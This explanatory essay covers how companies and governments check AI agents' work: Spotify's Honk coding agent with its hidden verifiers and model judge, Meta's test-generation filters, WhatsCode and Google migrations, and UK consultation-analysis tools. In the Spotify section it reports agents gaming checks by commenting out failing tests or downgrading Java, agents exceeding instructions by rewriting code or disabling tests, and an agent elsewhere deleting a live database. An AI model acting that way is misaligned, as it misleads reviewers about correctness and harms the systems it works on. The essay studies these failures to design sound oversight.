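Spotify, the music streaming company, has published an unusually detailed account of a background agent. Its engineers had long used a system called Fleet Management to make the same change across thousands of software components. Scripts handled simple updates well but exceptions poorly, and one script for updating Java dependencies grew to more than 20,000 lines. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* explains how the company began to replace such scripts with an agent, which it calls Honk, that follows written instructions. Honk submits its work as a *pull request*, a proposed code change that others can review before it joins the main code.

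Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* ranks three ways in which this can go wrong:

1. The agent produces no pull request. This is a minor annoyance, because someone can make the change by hand.
2. The pull request fails the automatic builds and tests. An engineer then has to decide whether half-broken code is worth repairing.
3. The pull request passes but the code does the wrong thing. Spotify considers this the most serious failure, because reviewers can easily miss it among thousands of changes.

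The most harmful failure on the list is therefore the silent one.

Before the agent can open a pull request, its code has to pass verifiers that format, build and test it. The agent has no information about what these verifiers do. It has one tool for checking its work, and the software behind that tool selects which verifiers to run. For example, a file named pom.xml activates the verifier for Maven, a build system for Java. The tool returns the relevant error messages, or a very short note if everything passed. This saves space in the model's limited working memory, and the agent needs no instructions for each build system. If a verifier still fails at the end, no pull request opens.

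Hiding the verifiers doesn't stop an agent from cheating, because an agent that can edit the tests doesn't need to know how they run. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026*, a report on a talk by two Spotify employees, describes early agents that commented out failing tests or switched to an older version of Java to make a build pass.

Spotify also restricts the agent's tools. The agent can read the relevant code, edit files and call the verifiers, while other software pushes the code and handles messages on Slack. It runs in an isolated container with few programs and almost no access to other systems. It can still write bad code, but it could hardly delete a live database, as the agent at PocketOS did.

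Verifiers can't check whether the agent did what it was asked to do. Some agents rewrote code or disabled unreliable tests without being told to. Spotify therefore added a model judge, which compared the original instructions with the changed code after the other checks had passed. Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected its work in half of the vetoed sessions.

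Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge against known correct verdicts, so these figures don't show how good it was. Some vetoes may have stopped useful work. A recovery doesn't prove that the agent had made a real mistake, since an agent can satisfy an overly strict judge by removing a valid change.

Spotify later removed the judge. According to InfoQ, the team found it too rigid because it blocked valid changes, and as models improved, verification steps in the prompt proved sufficient. As with the complaint summaries, a judge can become less useful as the model it checks improves. Suppose it catches 80% of bad changes and wrongly vetoes 10% of good ones:

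| Bad changes per 1,000 sessions | Correct vetoes | Wrong vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 |

The first row comes to 240 vetoes, close to Spotify's rate of one quarter. In the second row, most vetoes are wrong even though the judge is the same. Spotify's real error rates are unknown, so this is only one possible explanation. The judge might also have worked better with a different prompt.

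Spotify removed the judge but kept the builds, which now run in a service separate from the agent. Honk sends its code to that service, and a pull request opens only if the builds succeed. The removal therefore doesn't show that agents no longer need outside checks. It's also unclear whether more faulty changes got through without the judge, because the published accounts don't compare error rates before and after.

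People have become the bottleneck. Honk once took three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests, and six months later it took ten days. The speakers proposed letting the person in charge of a migration approve its pull requests, and perhaps merging documentation changes automatically. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority merged without human involvement. That total covers several years of Fleet Management, including pull requests from the simple scripts, so it doesn't measure how much of Honk's work goes unreviewed.

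### How does Meta filter AI-written tests?

Meta uses models to write software tests and discards most of the results automatically. In *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024) describe three filters. A new test has to build, pass five times in a row, and run code that the existing tests don't reach. Of every 100 candidates for two Instagram products, 75 built, 57 passed reliably and 25 reached new code. Engineers at Instagram and Facebook reviewed the tool's recommendations and accepted 73%.

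The filters can discard valuable tests. A test may fail because it found a real bug or because the test itself is wrong, and the software can't tell which, so it discards the test either way. The remaining tests check that the code keeps behaving as it does now, even where that behavior is wrong.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that plants artificial faults in the code, such as a privacy violation, and keeps a new test only if it passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version. Of the 571 tests it produced, 277 caught faults that no existing test did but added no coverage, so the older filter would have discarded them. Engineers again accepted 73% of the tests, but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, the intended target. A person still has to decide whether a planted fault matters, because the software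 can only prove that a test catches it.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which runs overnight on risky code changes from the previous day. It generates tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new code. Such a failure can mean that the new code has a bug or that an engineer changed the behaviour on purpose. Screening the failures with rules and model judges cut human review by about 70%.

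The team then asked engineers about 41 of these failures. Eight were confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. About 20% of the reports were right (plausible range 10% to 34%), but an engineer needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false one. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours, not counting the earlier review work. That is little time to spend to prevent four serious failures, although the figures don't show how many bugs the system missed.

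### What does an acceptance rate measure?

An acceptance rate can look like an accuracy score, but it also depends on who reviews the work and what counts as accepted. Mao, Kapus and colleagues (2025), in *WhatsCode*, describe an AI system at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, that produced more than 3,000 accepted code changes in 25 months. One of its jobs was to replace uses of an unsafe software library. It generated 632 changes, of which engineers accepted 252 without edits, edited and accepted 312, and abandoned 68. Sixteen of the abandoned changes were duplicates. The same results can produce three very different rates:

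| Way of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without edits, out of all changes | 252 / 632 | 40% |
| Accepted without edits, leaving out edited changes and duplicates | 252 / 304 | 83% |
| Accepted with or without edits, out of all changes | 564 / 632 | 89% |

Mao and colleagues report the 83% and the 89%. For a company that wants to merge changes without review, the 40% is the best starting point, because nobody would be there to edit them. It probably understates correctness, since most of the edits were minor, such as fixes to names and formatting.

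Across 11 types of code fix, the share of changes accepted without edits ranged from 9% to 100%, although the 100% came from only 15 changes. How the company organised reviews explains part of this range. The library replacements went to a dedicated team, while another type of fix, accepted 31% of the time, went to code owners across the organisation. Those owners more often ignored the proposals, which lowers the acceptance rate even if the changes are correct. The system eventually abandoned and recreated the ignored proposals.

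Acceptance rates can also overstate quality. Some reviewers approved AI-written changes because they assumed the changes had no effect, and took no responsibility for them. Mao and colleagues found that WhatsCode's failures included subtle logic errors and unintended side effects, which can pass basic checks and appear only under certain conditions. WhatsCode therefore runs low-risk tasks autonomously and gives people more control as the risk rises.

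*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to convert identification numbers (IDs) from 32 to 64 bits. A signed 32-bit number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a growing system can run out of IDs. Software searched the code every night for places that might need to change, and a model edited the files.

Each edited file went through six checks, starting with the one that took the least compute. The first three screened out failed responses, edits that changed only the spacing, and code that a parser couldn't read or that was effectively unchanged. The model then had to confirm that the edit was necessary. Finally, the code had to build and pass its tests. This order avoided running a long test suite on obviously broken files.

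In 12 months, three developers completed 39 migrations with 595 code changes. People wrote 26% of the changes themselves. The model generated the other 74%, but people edited more than half of those, so only 36% of all changes had no human edits. The system ran overnight, but a developer inspected every change, and the code's owners had to approve it before it took effect. For the two largest migrations, the company also released the changes slowly to watch for problems.

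The developers estimated that the system halved the time they needed, but they didn't measure it. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a wider programme in which a migration counts as successful if AI saves at least half of the total time, including reviews and release. This criterion doesn't measure errors, so a migration can count as successful even if one of its changes causes a fault a month after release.

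### What if there is no single right answer?

Governments often ask the public to comment on a proposed policy and then have to summarise thousands of written responses. The British government has developed AI tools that list the main themes and then assign themes to each response. People can legitimately disagree about which themes a response contains, so no verifier can decide which assignment is correct.

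The evaluations use the *F1 score* to measure how closely the tool's themes match a reviewer's. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls when the tool assigns a theme that the reviewer rejects or misses one that the reviewer adds. If the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer chooses A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

The largest of these tests covered a consultation on disability benefits. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses that a tool called Consult had already labelled. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of the responses in the main phase, and the F1 score was 0.816. In an earlier phase, two people reviewed the same responses, and their F1 score with each other was 0.710. The Incubator, a government team that develops Consult, concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process.

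The design favours the tool, because the reviewers started from its answers and edited them. Suppose two reviewers each correct mistakes in a different 20% of the tool's answers. Each reviewer agrees with the tool on 80% of the responses, but they agree with each other on only 60%. The tool would then seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other, even though it got at least 40% of the responses wrong.

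A fairer test has people choose themes without seeing the tool's choices. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test for a different tool, which had an F1 score of 0.75 when people had worked independently and 0.93 when they had edited its output. People's tendency to keep what the tool had chosen (anchoring) may explain part of the gap, but the two tests also used different consultation questions.

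Omissions were a particular problem in the first live test of Consult, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report in their own *Consult Evaluation* that reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, often for a theme missing from the list, while Consult used it only 47 times. Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or only marked a negative response. In an independent test, the Department for Transport's tool found about 75% of the themes that people had identified.

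Officials mostly care about which themes are common, so random errors in single responses may do little harm. In the Scottish test, correcting the labels usually moved a theme by about one place or less in the ranking. But errors don't always cancel out. For one question, Consult repeatedly added theme A where it didn't belong and missed theme B. It ranked A first with 318 responses and B second with 277. After people corrected the labels, B led with 329 and A had 250.

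The teams differ in how much they ask people to check. The Scottish reviewers wanted more confidence in the tool before they would check only a sample of responses. The Department for Transport recommends that people always review the list of themes, but makes a formal check of the labels optional. This makes sense because a missing theme affects the whole analysis, while a wrong label affects one response. Officials would still need to check some labels to detect a systematic error like the one with themes A and B.

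### Why is code unusually easy to verify?

The available checks differ greatly between these kinds of work.

| Work | Checks before the result takes effect | Later evidence of mistakes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code migration | Builds, tests, comparison with the old version, code review | Crashes, user reports | Wrong behaviour that no test covers |
| Invoice processing | Arithmetic, purchase orders, supplier records | Suppliers' statements | A plausible error that matches the other records |
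| Insurance requests | Fixed steps, a model judge, expert review of doubtful cases | Refusals and delays | A weak request that looks complete |
| Consultation analysis | Approval of the theme list, human labels on a sample | Little that is clear-cut | Missing themes and systematic mislabelling |

Code has the advantage that it can be checked by running it. A build takes minutes and shows whether the parts fit together, and tests can be repeated easily. Developers have often been writing tests for years before they start using an agent. In a migration, the old version's output can also be used to check much of the new version, because most of the program should behave as it did before.

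Developers can also reject code easily. A proposed change stays separate from the live system until someone merges it, so if it fails, the old code keeps working. Meta could discard three quarters of its generated tests and still benefit from the rest. Rejection is harder to absorb in an accounts department, because a clerk has to process every invoice that the system rejects.

Passing checks is weak evidence if the checks are incomplete. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), 252 of the 340 agent runs that completed a code migration broke some of the program's existing behaviour. In the first phase of *XStack* (2026), a benchmark for moving machine-learning code to different chips, judges rejected 28 of the 58 results that an automatic grader had passed.

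In a simple example from Google's paper, a program reads the first bit of a product's identification number by shifting the number 31 places. After the change to 64 bits, the program needs to shift the number 63 places. The old line still builds, so only a suitable test would reveal the mistake. Google therefore told the model to put larger numbers in the tests as well. But one model edits both the code and its tests, so they can share a mistake, as they did in Wu's assistant. The code's owner should therefore look at the tests too.

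Some of code's advantages can be reproduced in other work. Invoice teams can hold entries in a staging area so that unchecked invoices stay out of the ledger, much as a pull request keeps unchecked changes out of the main code, and they can check the amounts against purchase orders. Consultation teams have nothing like a purchase order to check against, so the closest substitute is to have two people label the same sample before either sees the tool's answers.
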